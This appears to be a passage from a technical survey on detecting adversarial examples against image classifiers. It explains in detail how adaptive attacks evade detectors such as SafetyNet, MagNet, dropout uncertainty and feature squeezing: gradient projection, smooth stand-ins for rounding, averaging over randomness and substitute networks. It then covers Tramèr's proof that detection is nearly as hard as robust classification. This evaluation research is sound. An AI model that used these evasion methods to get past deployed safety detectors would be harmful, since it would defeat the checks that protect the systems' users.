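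An attacker needed a different loss function to evade dropout uncertainty, which relies on randomness. Carlini and Wagner built no adaptive attack on Li and Li's cascade or on the discrepancy test, because both had already failed to detect the ordinary attack. The cascade's resistance to an attacker who knows it therefore remained untested, given the doubts about how Carlini and Wagner ran it.

### How a poor attack makes a detector look strong

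An adaptive attack can fail because the detector is good or because the attacker's search is bad, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Carlini and Wagner found that attacking with the most obvious loss function often made a defence look far more robust than it was.

The usual problem is scale. No single value of c works if a penalty is nearly flat at the start of the search and steep at the end, which is also why the original attack avoids class probabilities. For example, suppose that density is measured from one training image and σ is 1, so that an image at distance d has density K = exp(−d²). The slope of K is about 0.0000009 at d = 4 and 0.74 at d = 1, some 800,000 times as steep. An attacker who penalised low K directly would get almost no guidance when the image was far from the training image. The slope of −log K is 8 at d = 4 and 2 at d = 1, so one value of c can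 serve for both. Biggio and colleagues had similarly warned that their own density term has no real influence unless its weight brings it up to the scale of the classifier's score.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's failed attempt to evade their own detector may be another case. Their search used penalties that grow without limit, and such penalties can easily make a search stall.

A weighted sum can also fail when both terms are well scaled. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) described how an attack with a fixed limit on distortion can use up the allowed distortion pushing the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label. They called this perturbation waste. A fixed weighting between the two goals, as in Metzen and colleagues' dynamic adversary, can have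 the same problem.

Their remedy is to work on one goal at a time. Each step lowers the classifier's loss if the classifier does not yet give the target label, and lowers the detector's score if it does. A second version also removes from each step the part that would affect the other goal. Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient of the classifier's loss is (1, 0), and the gradient of the detector's score is (−0.8, 0.6). A step against the first gradient lowers the classifier's loss by 1 per unit of length but raises the detector's score by 0.8. Subtracting the first gradient's component along the second leaves (0.36, 0.48), which is at a right angle to the detector's gradient. A step against this direction lowers the classifier's loss by 0.6 per unit of length and, to a first approximation, does not change the detector's score.

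Bryniarski and colleagues tried both versions on detectors from four papers published between 2019 and 2021. In the original tests, attacks with pixel changes of up to 0.01 had succeeded at most 13% of the time. With the same limit and a false positive rate of 5%, the better version for each detector succeeded between 83% and 100% of the time, even though each attack had to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class, picked at random. They could run only one version on one of the detectors, which they had partly rebuilt. Against another detector, a network trained on the activations of fully connected layers, one version succeeded 37% of the time and the other 83%.

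### Attackers without the detector's parameters

Carlini and Wagner tested whether keeping the detector's parameters secret would stop an attacker. They split the training data in half. The defender trained on one half, and the attacker trained a substitute on the other.

The transfer attack succeeded 98% of the time both against Grosse and colleagues' extra class, with an average distortion of 5.3, and against networks with no defence, with an average distortion of 5.1. People would probably notice changes this large, so keeping the classifier secret does make the attacker's job harder on MNIST. Adding the extra class raises the average distortion by only 4%. The results for Gong and colleagues' detector were the same.

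Grosse and colleagues had reached a much more hopeful conclusion from a similar experiment. They gave the attacker a substitute network with its own outlier class, trained on the same data as the defended network. Only about 6.7% of the saliency-map examples fooled the defended MNIST network, and none of the fast-gradient examples with ε above 0.4 did. Their attacker knew more than the one in the later test but did far worse, which suggests that the results differed mainly because of the attack method.

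For the inner-layer detector, Carlini and Wagner let the attacker know the classifier and hid only the detector. Low-confidence examples made against one detector fooled another 84% of the time. High-confidence examples raised this to 98%, for 28% more distortion. (The paper gives the dataset as MNIST, probably by mistake, since the rest of its evaluation of this detector uses CIFAR-10.)

The density detector was the easiest to imitate. The only part of it an attacker might not know is its training images, and even the full-knowledge attack used a random sample of just 100 of them to estimate the density. When the defender used 95% of the training data and the attacker had only the remaining 5%, the attack worked just as well, with no more distortion, because an estimate of where natural images lie does not depend much on which natural images are used.

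### Why a difference on average gives way

The detectors had found real differences, some of them large. A simplified calculation shows why even a large difference can be easy to remove.

Suppose that, close to an image, both the classifier and the detector are linear. A change δ alters the label once w · δ reaches some value m, and it moves the detector's statistic by a · δ, where a has length 1. The shortest change that alters the label runs along w and has length m/‖w‖. If φ is now the angle between w and a, this change moves the statistic by (m/‖w‖) · cos φ. The shortest change that alters the label and leaves the statistic exactly where it was has length

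m / (‖w‖ · sin φ)

Avoiding the detector therefore multiplies the distortion by 1/sin φ.

For example, an attack with a distortion of 2 and an angle whose cosine is 0.1 shifts the statistic by 0.2. If natural images have a standard deviation of only 0.02 in this direction, the attack moves every image by ten standard deviations, and the detector's AUC is practically 1. Yet the attacker can cancel the shift completely by increasing the distortion from 2 to 2.01.

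The detector's accuracy depends on how large the shift is compared with natural variation, but the extra distortion needed to evade it depends only on the angle between the direction it measures and w. At 30 degrees the distortion doubles, and at 10 degrees it rises almost sixfold. In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, a direction chosen at random is nearly always close to a right angle from w, so evasion adds little distortion. Measuring many statistics helps only modestly. If a detector held a CIFAR-10 image fixed in 1,024 random directions, a third of the total, the distortion would typically rise by about 22%.

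This is only a sketch, because real networks are not linear and detectors do not measure random directions, but it fits several of the results. The border pixels of MNIST digits vary so little that even a faint change there is large by comparison, but leaving them black hardly hinders an attack. Li and Li had likewise set aside their own 99% accurate classifier because the components it used contributed almost nothing to the label. The density score comes from the layer that feeds directly into the logits, so it is difficult to change the label without affecting the score, and on MNIST it was the hardest defence in the table to evade. The sketch does not explain why the density score was useless on CIFAR-10.

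The original evidence could not have revealed this weakness, because it came from attacks that sought only to change the label with as little distortion as possible. Such attacks do not control any other statistic. If thousands of the resulting images show the same shift, then the smallest label-changing alterations resemble one another. Slightly larger alterations may not show that shift, and an attacker needs only one of them. To prevent this, a detector would have to measure something that every small, label-changing alteration must disturb. Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody yet knew of such a property. Their experiments support that conclusion for the defences they attacked, but do not prove that no such property exists.

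### The cost of computation

In a footnote to the October 2017 version of their paper, Grosse and colleagues accepted that attacks based on optimisation could get past their approach, but replied that these attacks require more computation.

The computation needed to evade a detector could matter to an attacker who needs millions of images, but it is a weak defence against one who needs a few. Bryniarski and colleagues ran their attacks on a single graphics processor, in a few minutes for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet. The detector also accounts for little of the computation. Carlini and Wagner used the same kind of optimisation to find the closest adversarial examples for undefended networks, and Grosse and colleagues' network added only one logit to it.

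### Rules for testing a detector

Carlini and Wagner ended their survey with five recommendations, and noted that most of the papers they had examined followed none of them:

1. Test against the strongest known attacks. The fast gradient sign and saliency-map methods are acceptable as a first check only.
2. Show that attacks designed for the defence fail. To do this, construct a differentiable function that is lowest when an image fools both the classifier and the detector, and minimise it with a strong iterative attack.
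3. Report true and false positive rates, not just accuracy.
4. Use more datasets than MNIST.
5. Release the source code.

The fourth rule came from finding that defences tried only on MNIST tended to do worse on CIFAR-10, where some missed even fast-gradient images. The second rule is the hardest to satisfy properly, because the people running the attack have usually just invented the defence. They have little reason to want the attack to succeed, and a half-hearted attempt still technically meets the rule.

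Later work has mostly tried to make that rule stricter. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect, and blamed this largely on the difficulty of evaluating security. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences. They first read about each one to find reasons it might still be vulnerable, then designed an attack to test those ideas. They said some of the underlying techniques might improve robustness, but only a strong adaptive evaluation could show it.

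An attack can also contain errors that make a sound defence look broken, such as targeting a slightly altered copy of the defence or miscounting successes. Bryniarski and colleagues guarded against this by sending their images for two of the detectors to the people who had built those detectors, who confirmed that the images evaded detection. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) recommends saving the finished adversarial images to disk and using a separate program to run them through the unmodified defence.

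## Do hidden gradients, randomness or several detectors together stop such an attacker?

Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attacks follow gradients, which show how each pixel affects the detector's score. Some defenders responded by building detectors with no useful gradient. Others varied the defence at random from one run to the next, or used several detectors that the attacker had to fool at once.

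### Statistics without a gradient

Li and Li claimed that their cascade essentially prevents gradient-based attacks because it uses extremes and percentiles, which are not subdifferentiable. Loosely speaking, these statistics lack even the generalised slopes that optimisers use where a function has a corner. An attacker would have to search without gradients, and the best such method Li and Li had tried could handle only several hundred variables, far fewer than the number of pixel values in a photograph.

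The claim is too strong. A filter's largest response is its response at one location, so raising that response by 0.01 raises the maximum by 0.01. A percentile behaves the same way until a different location takes that rank. Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations, and training routinely passes gradients through them. The cascade's yes-or-no decisions have no useful gradient, but each one comes from a linear score that does. Because Li and Li's cascade accepts an image as soon as one stage classifies it as normal, an attacker only has to fool one stage.

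### SafetyNet

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, obstructed gradients more thoroughly. They supposed that adversarial images produce unusual patterns of activation in a network's late layers, and built a detector that checks the pattern:

1. Read the ReLU activations of a late layer.
2. Replace each activation with one of two or four fixed levels. The resulting list is a code, c.
3. Compare c with the codes cᵢ of natural and adversarial training images, using a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel.

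The machine's score is

f(c) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

Here yᵢ marks training image i as natural or adversarial, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b.

The threshold and the kernel both block the gradient. With a threshold of 1, activations of 0.2 and 0.9 both become 0, so a small change to either doesn't change the code. The kernel is nearly flat far from the stored codes. If σ is 1, a stored code that differs from c in 2 binary digits contributes e⁻¹, or 0.37, to the score, while one that differs in 20 contributes about 0.00005. Changing one more digit in the second case hardly changes the score.

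Lu and colleagues also noticed that adversarial images classified with high confidence had more abnormal codes, which made them easier to detect than low-confidence ones. They therefore rejected any image whose second-highest class probability was more than a quarter of the highest for CIFAR-10, or more than half for ImageNet. An attacker then has to make the classifier confident while keeping the code normal. This check alone rejects 7.2% of natural CIFAR-10 images and 11.0% of natural ImageNet images.

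They attacked the classifier and the detector together. The table shows the share of images that fooled the classifier and passed both the detector and the confidence check. For comparison, it includes an inner-layer detector like that of Metzen and colleagues, with the same confidence check.

| Attack | SafetyNet, CIFAR-10 | Inner-layer detector, CIFAR-10 | SafetyNet, ImageNet | Inner-layer detector, ImageNet |
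|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 9.9% | 19.7% | 23.2% | 52.6% |
| L2 | 7.3% | 11.6% | 15.1% | 26.7% |
| Fast gradient sign | 3.4% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 12.2% |
| DeepFool | 8.3% | 35.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

SafetyNet's clearest advantage was against DeepFool images without the confidence check. On CIFAR-10, 22.0% of these images got past SafetyNet, while 96.2% got past the inner-layer detector.

The other attacks were probably weak. Carlini and Wagner completely defeated an inner-layer detector on CIFAR-10, but in this test the L2 attack got only 12.3% of images past such a detector, even without the confidence check. Each group trained its own detector, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the test made a breakable type of detector look strong, so it is poor evidence that SafetyNet is secure.

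### Getting around a missing gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to attack defences that obstruct gradients, and described three ways a defence can do this. It can use operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding. It can add randomness, so that each gradient reflects only one random draw. Or it can chain so many computations together that the gradient becomes close to zero or extremely large.

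Their answer to rounding is to use the real defence when computing the output, and a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. If a step g changes its input only slightly, the simplest stand-in treats g as if it did nothing:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Suppose a defence rounds a pixel value of 0.45 down to 0. The true gradient is zero, because 0.46 also rounds to 0. The attacker instead asks how the classifier would respond if the rounded value rose, and moves the original pixel in that direction. After enough steps the pixel passes 0.5 and the rounded value changes.

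Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in for both computations often worked far worse or not at all. Lu and colleagues had tried attacking a smoothed version of their detector, SafetyNet, that had a gradual curve in place of the steps and a wider kernel. They thought the attack failed because a version smooth enough to search was no longer close enough to the real detector. Keeping the real detector for the output avoids much of this conflict between smoothness and accuracy.

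The study covered nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obstructed gradients, and the new attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partially. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to about 8/255, the network was still 50% accurate under its inventors' own attack but 0% accurate under the new one. Neither SafetyNet nor Li and Li's cascade was among the nine, so the study provides a method for attacking them but doesn't show whether it works on them.

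It also lists warning signs that a defence only hides its gradients. One is that attacks transferred from another network work better than direct ones. This should not happen, because an attacker with full access can use the transferred images too.

SafetyNet shows this sign. Lu and colleagues used it in a system that judges whether a photograph and its depth map show a real scene. When they tried to make real scenes look fake, the direct attack on classifier and detector succeeded 3.7% of the time, an attack that ignored the detector 5.0%, and images transferred from a different network 27.2%. Unless the transferred images contained much larger changes, the 3.7% reflects a poor search. Making fake scenes look real matters more for this system, and the gap there was small. The direct attack succeeded 16.3% of the time and the best transfer 17.2%, while the system accepted 9.7% of fake scenes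 with no attack.

### A direct test of SafetyNet

Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, attacked SafetyNet without using its gradients. Lu and colleagues had not published their code, so Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt the system for MNIST, where the rebuilt detector was 95.2% accurate. Their attacker can submit images and see the logits and the detector's output, but not the parameters.

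The attacker adds random noise of various strengths to the digits and records SafetyNet's outputs. The attacker then trains two ordinary networks to reproduce the logits and a third to reproduce the detector's score from the pixels alone. These substitutes have usable gradients, so the attacker runs a Carlini-Wagner attack on them and checks each result against the real system.

With the noise, the substitute learns how the real outputs change around each image. On an undefended MNIST network, adding noise cut the average distortion from 3.10 to 1.57, compared with 1.25 for a direct attack with full knowledge.

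Against SafetyNet, the attack succeeded on 98 of 100 digits, with an average distortion of 3.37, about twice what the same method needed without a defence. SafetyNet therefore made the attack harder but rarely stopped it. The main limitations are that Hashemi and colleagues had to choose the quantisation thresholds themselves and tested only MNIST.

### Averaging over the randomness

Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector flags an image if the network's predictions vary when random units are switched off. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it by adding the uncertainty score to the combined function they had used against other detectors. The detector still caught 60% of the images, because the score depends on class probabilities and its slope varies too much for any single value of c to work.

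They then left the score out of the objective. They sampled K versions of the network, each with a fixed set of units switched off, and attacked all of them at once:

ℓ′(x′) = (1/K) · Σ ℓⱼ(x′)

Here ℓⱼ is the usual penalty for missing the target class, computed from the logits of version j. If enough versions assign the input to the target class, a newly drawn version probably will too. Agreement on the label does not guarantee low uncertainty, since two versions can agree on the target class but give it probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time.

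The attack needed larger changes, with the average distortion rising from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered this defence the only one of the ten that was not completely broken, and saw randomness as the most promising direction for future work.

They attributed the increase to the attacker having to fool versions of the network that did not exist during the attack, which is much like fooling a network whose parameters are secret. On CIFAR-10, examples that transfer between networks need about four times as much distortion as those that do not. Dropout therefore removes much of the advantage of knowing the parameters, but adds little against an attacker who does not know them. On MNIST, examples made for one randomised network fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time, and 98% of the time once the distortion rose to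 4.23.

Averaging over random draws works against other random defences because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. One defence that Athalye and colleagues studied randomly resizes and pads each ImageNet photograph. Its inventors had called an attack over many such choices "computationally impossible", and their strongest attack left the network 32.8% accurate. Averaging reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

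### MagNet's random autoencoders

MagNet passes each image through a randomly chosen autoencoder. Meng and Chen compared this to cryptography, where a cipher can be public because its security depends on a secret key chosen from a very large number of possible keys.

The comparison is weak in two ways. First, MagNet chose among only eight autoencoders, and an attacker can try to fool all eight. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) suggests that averaging over them would add only trivial computation. Second, autoencoders trained to rebuild the same kind of image are likely to share weaknesses, whereas a wrong guess at a good cipher's key reveals nothing useful about the right one.

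Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, exploited that similarity. They gave the attacker the classifier but none of MagNet's own parameters, the setting in which Meng and Chen had claimed security. The attacker trained 32 autoencoders and looked for images that still fooled the classifier after passing through each one, and that also passed the matching detectors. The attacker's detectors were stricter than MagNet's, flagging 1% of natural images instead of 0.1%, so that the finished images would pass the real ones with some margin.

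The images then fooled a MagNet with 16 different autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The average distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

An attacker may not even need to know that MagNet is in use. In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) used the elastic-net attack, which adds the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) to the Carlini-Wagner objective. The attack removes small changes to unimportant pixels and concentrates on the pixels that matter most. About 90% of its MNIST images and 80% of its CIFAR-10 images got past MagNet, compared with 10% and 52% for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, though the elastic-net images had more L2 distortion. The researchers trained their own MagNet and could not reproduce the original's strong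 results, so the CIFAR-10 figures in particular may understate the defence. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* reports that the elastic-net attack can also get past feature squeezing.

### Combining weak defences

If each detector misses different attacks, several together might miss very few. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Adversarial Example Defenses* on three combinations, against an attacker who knew everything about each combination.

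The first defense that He and colleagues tested was feature squeezing, which combines rounding and median smoothing because the two undo different attacks. Their attack followed gradients through the original and smoothed versions of the image and ignored the rounded version, because rounding leaves no useful gradient. They checked every intermediate image against the full detector and restarted from random points. The attack succeeded for every image on both datasets. The table gives the average distortions.

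| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding alone (1 bit and 3 bits) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 by 2 median smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, with the detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, the figure of 0.945 for rounding alone is too high, because the search must have missed closer adversarial examples. It makes the combination seem easier to fool than rounding alone, which is hard to believe. An image can pass the detector only if its rounded version gets nearly the same prediction as the original, so an image that fools the combination will almost always fool rounding too.

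The MNIST result depends on the detector's threshold. He and colleagues used 0.3076, from an early version of feature squeezing, and their adversarial images scored 0.209 on average. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0029 in the final version, which would catch an image with that score. The search only had to find images scoring below 0.3076, so the result does not show whether an attacker could get below 0.0029. A stricter threshold would help less on CIFAR-10, where the adversarial images scored 0.168 on average and the natural ones 0.225.

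Abbasi and Gagné proposed the second combination, an ensemble of specialists. For each of the ten digits, one specialist learns only the classes that attacks most often confuse with that digit, and another learns the remaining classes. A generalist learns all ten. If the 21 classifiers disagree, the system treats the image as suspicious. In each pair, exactly one specialist covers any given digit, so an attacker has to make ten specialists and the generalist all choose the same wrong digit. He et al. added up the penalties for those eleven classifiers and fooled the ensemble on every image, with an average distortion of 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier.

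For the third, they combined detectors that nobody had designed to work together: Gong and colleagues' separate network, Metzen and colleagues' inner-layer detector and Feinman and colleagues' density score. The system rejected a CIFAR-10 image if any of the three flagged it. The attack treated the highest of the three scores as the output of a single detector, and the average distortion rose only from 0.11 to 0.18.

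He and colleagues suspected that images made to evade one detector often evade the others too. They measured how often this happened:

| Made to evade | Also evades Gong | Also evades Metzen | Also evades Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | – |

The last column is weak support, because Carlini and Wagner had already found the density score ineffective on CIFAR-10. The two trained detectors overlapped only partly, so transfer alone doesn't explain why the detectors were easy to evade together. Geometry may explain the rest, since an attacker who must avoid three directions out of 3,072 still has thousands left.

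Combining detectors also causes more false alarms if the system rejects every image that any of them flags. If three detectors each independently flag 5% of natural images, together they flag about 14%.

*ATHENA* (2020) agrees that two or three transformations of the data are rarely enough against every attack, but argues that many diverse ones can make up for each other's weaknesses. It trains a separate classifier on each transformed version and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote.

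### Higher cost or real protection?

Most of these defences forced the attacker to make larger changes, but that helps only if the changes become visible. The last column below shows each average distortion as if it were spread evenly over the image.

| Defence | Dataset | Distortion compared with no defence | Change per pixel value, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 1.8 times | 34 |
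| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | about 5 times | 5 |
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.4 times | 20 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.5 times | 2 |
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 3.4 times | 43 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 2.8 times | 3 |
| Ensemble of specialists | MNIST | 1.8 times | 23 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 1.6 times | 1 |

On MNIST, dropout and feature squeezing increase the changes an attacker must make to about the level where people begin to notice them, which is a modest gain. On CIFAR-10, the changes start so small that Carlini and Wagner judged them imperceptible even after a fivefold increase.

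Forcing an attacker to use more computation helps a defender less than forcing larger distortions. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second, if both attacks need the same distortion.

Limiting an attacker's access can be a more useful way to hinder an attack. Hashemi and colleagues trained their substitutes on SafetyNet's answers to about 70,000 noisy digits, then checked up to 900 candidates per image against the real system. A service that limited how many images each user could submit, or that hid its logits, would make this attack much harder. These restrictions would not stop the attack on MagNet, in which the attacker already had the classifier and practised entirely on self-built copies of the defence.

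## Is detecting adversarial inputs easier than classifying them correctly?

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a limit on how much easier detection can be than correct classification, which many researchers who built detectors had believed was the harder problem. One can turn any detector that withstands every change up to a distance ε into a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2. The classifier would be far too slow to use, but it would need no new training data.

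### Scoring a system that may refuse to answer

Robust accuracy needs a small adjustment for a system that can reject inputs. Let f(x) be either a class or ⊥, which stands for "rejected", and let d measure the size of a change. The system fails on a natural input x with correct label y if

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

The robust error with rejection is the share of natural inputs on which the system fails. Rejecting a natural input counts as a failure, because otherwise a system could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Rejecting an altered input never counts as a failure, even if the alteration is harmless. This makes the definition lenient toward detectors. A detector could reject every input altered by random noise without raising its error, whereas Feinman and colleagues required theirs to accept noisy images.

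### From a detector to a classifier

Given an input x̂ that an attacker may have altered, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the points within ε/2 of x̂ for any point that the detector accepts, and return the label of that point.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

Suppose the detector succeeds on a natural input x at distance ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x̂.

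The search may find some other accepted point x′ first, but that does no harm. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector either rejects or correctly labels each point within ε of x. It accepted x′, so the label of x′ must be y. The classifier is therefore right whenever the detector succeeds on x, and its robust error at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε. The classifier's error on natural inputs is also no higher, since it copies every label the detector gives.

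Suppose inputs are points on a line, and the natural inputs are 0, which belongs to class A, and 10, which belongs to class B. A detector answers "A" from −1 to 1 and "B" from 9 to 11, and rejects everything else. It is robust at ε = 8, because no point within 8 of 0 gets the label B and no point within 8 of 10 gets the label A. If an attacker moves 0 to 4, the detector rejects 4, so the classifier searches the points within 4 of it, from 0 to 8. The detector accepts only those between 0 and 1, and labels them all A, which is correct. If the attacker could move 0 to 5, the search would run from 1 to 9 and could return either label, so the classifier's guarantee extends only to ε/2, which is 4 here.

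Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer valid message.

The theorem also carries some known limits over from classifiers to detectors. If no classifier can combine a certain accuracy on natural inputs with a certain robustness at ε, then no detector can combine them at 2ε. (The paper gives the distance for detectors as ε/2, but its theorem supports only 2ε.)

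### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proved a converse, that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2 of it, meaning any input too close to a decision boundary. Suppose it accepted an input x̂ that lay within ε of the original x and had the wrong label. Every point within ε/2 of x̂ would then have the same wrong label, including the point halfway between x̂ and x. That point is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier would not be robust at x either.

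On the line, a classifier that switches from A to B at 5 is robust at distance 4 for both natural inputs, which are at 1 and 9. The rule turns this classifier into a detector that rejects everything between 1 and 9 and is robust at distance 8.

The paper states the converse for any measure of distance, but the proof requires a point halfway between x and x̂. Such a point doesn't always exist under the L0 distance, which counts changed pixels. For example, if x and x̂ differ in a single pixel, no image is at an L0 distance of 1/2 from both.

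A detector built by the converse is less accurate on natural inputs, because it rejects every one that lies near a boundary. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists CIFAR-10 models from 2021 that label about 88.5% of natural images correctly and about 64% under changes of up to 8/255. For a model from the same work, the best accuracy that Tramèr reports under changes of up to 4/255 is about 79%. These figures suggest that adding a reject option by this rule would raise such a model's robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 64% to 79%, but lower its accuracy on natural images from 88.5% to 79%. That gain is useful for a system that can tolerate rejecting many natural images, but it is far smaller than the gains claimed in most detector papers.

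Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no change within the limit succeeds, follow the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered was robust on 39% of images at 4/255, and a certified detector was robust on 37% at 8/255. With both distances doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. The match is suggestive, but the theorem does not require it. Unlimited computing time would plausibly improve certified classifiers, since a defender could then certify an image by checking every possible change within the limit.

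### What the proof leaves out

The proof does not account for computing time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each can change by at most 4/255, it has up to nine possible settings, so a full search would cover up to 9³⁰⁷² images. A gradient search would be faster but might miss the accepted points. So a practical detector could exist even if no practical classifier matched it.

How much this matters depends on whether unlimited computing time would make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts that it would, because the limit seems to be the amount of training data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the difficulty is achieving similar robustness on new images. For one artificial task, earlier researchers had proved that robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, even with unlimited computing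 power.

Later progress weakens this argument a little. The current record holder on CIFAR-10 trained on 300 million synthetic images, and RobustBench lists it as using no extra data, so computation has partly replaced data. But that computation happened during training, whereas the classifier in the proof does its extra computation after an input arrives.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, found that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification but not for generative tasks. A revised version from October 2026, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proves that a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. The proof concerns generative tasks and relies on several cryptographic assumptions, so it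 leaves the question open for image classifiers.

The reduction also doesn't apply to detectors that recognise only particular attacks, such as fast-gradient images, because it assumes that the detector withstands every change within the limit. Recognising a known attack can be much easier than classifying correctly, and many of the detectors from 2016 and 2017 did it very well. The reduction also doesn't cover attacks without a suitable measure of size. For example, researchers usually describe an adversarial patch, a conspicuous sticker placed in the scene, by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, which doesn't obey the triangle inequality that the proof needs.

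### Fourteen detectors checked

The reduction is most useful for testing whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. For example, a claim of 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known figure was about 79%. Either the detector implies a breakthrough in robust classification, or the claim is wrong.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Few papers reported robust accuracy with rejection, so for the others Tramèr estimated it from their error rates:

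robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + classifier's error on natural inputs)

The false negative rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector misses. The sum may count the same image twice, in which case the true total is lower and the claim is stronger.

A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues is an example. Their CIFAR-10 classifier mislabelled 5% of natural images. Against adaptive attacks with an L2 distortion of up to 4, the detector missed at most 19% of adversarial images and flagged at most 20% of natural ones. These figures imply an accuracy under attack of at least 100 − (5 + 19 + 20) = 56%. If that claim is right, then by the theorem an equally accurate classifier must exist for distortions of up to 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of at that distortion achieved 10%. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues allowed a distortion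 of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker can often succeed at that distortion by submitting a natural digit of the wrong class, so if an attack failed, its search method must have been poor.

The table gives most of the results, including those for five other detectors from 2019 by Miller and colleagues, Ma and Liu, Roth and colleagues, Jha and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues. A claim is implausible if its value in the fourth column exceeds its value in the fifth.

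| Detector | Dataset | Limit on changes | Claimed accuracy with rejection, at least | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma, Li and colleagues | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
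| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Ma and Liu | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
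| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

All but two of the 14 detectors, those by Roth and colleagues and Jha and colleagues, implied a classifier more robust than any known. None of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most of the gaps between implied and known robustness are large, but a few are only a few percentage points, and some comparisons are inexact. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for instance, used the smaller Tiny-ImageNet.

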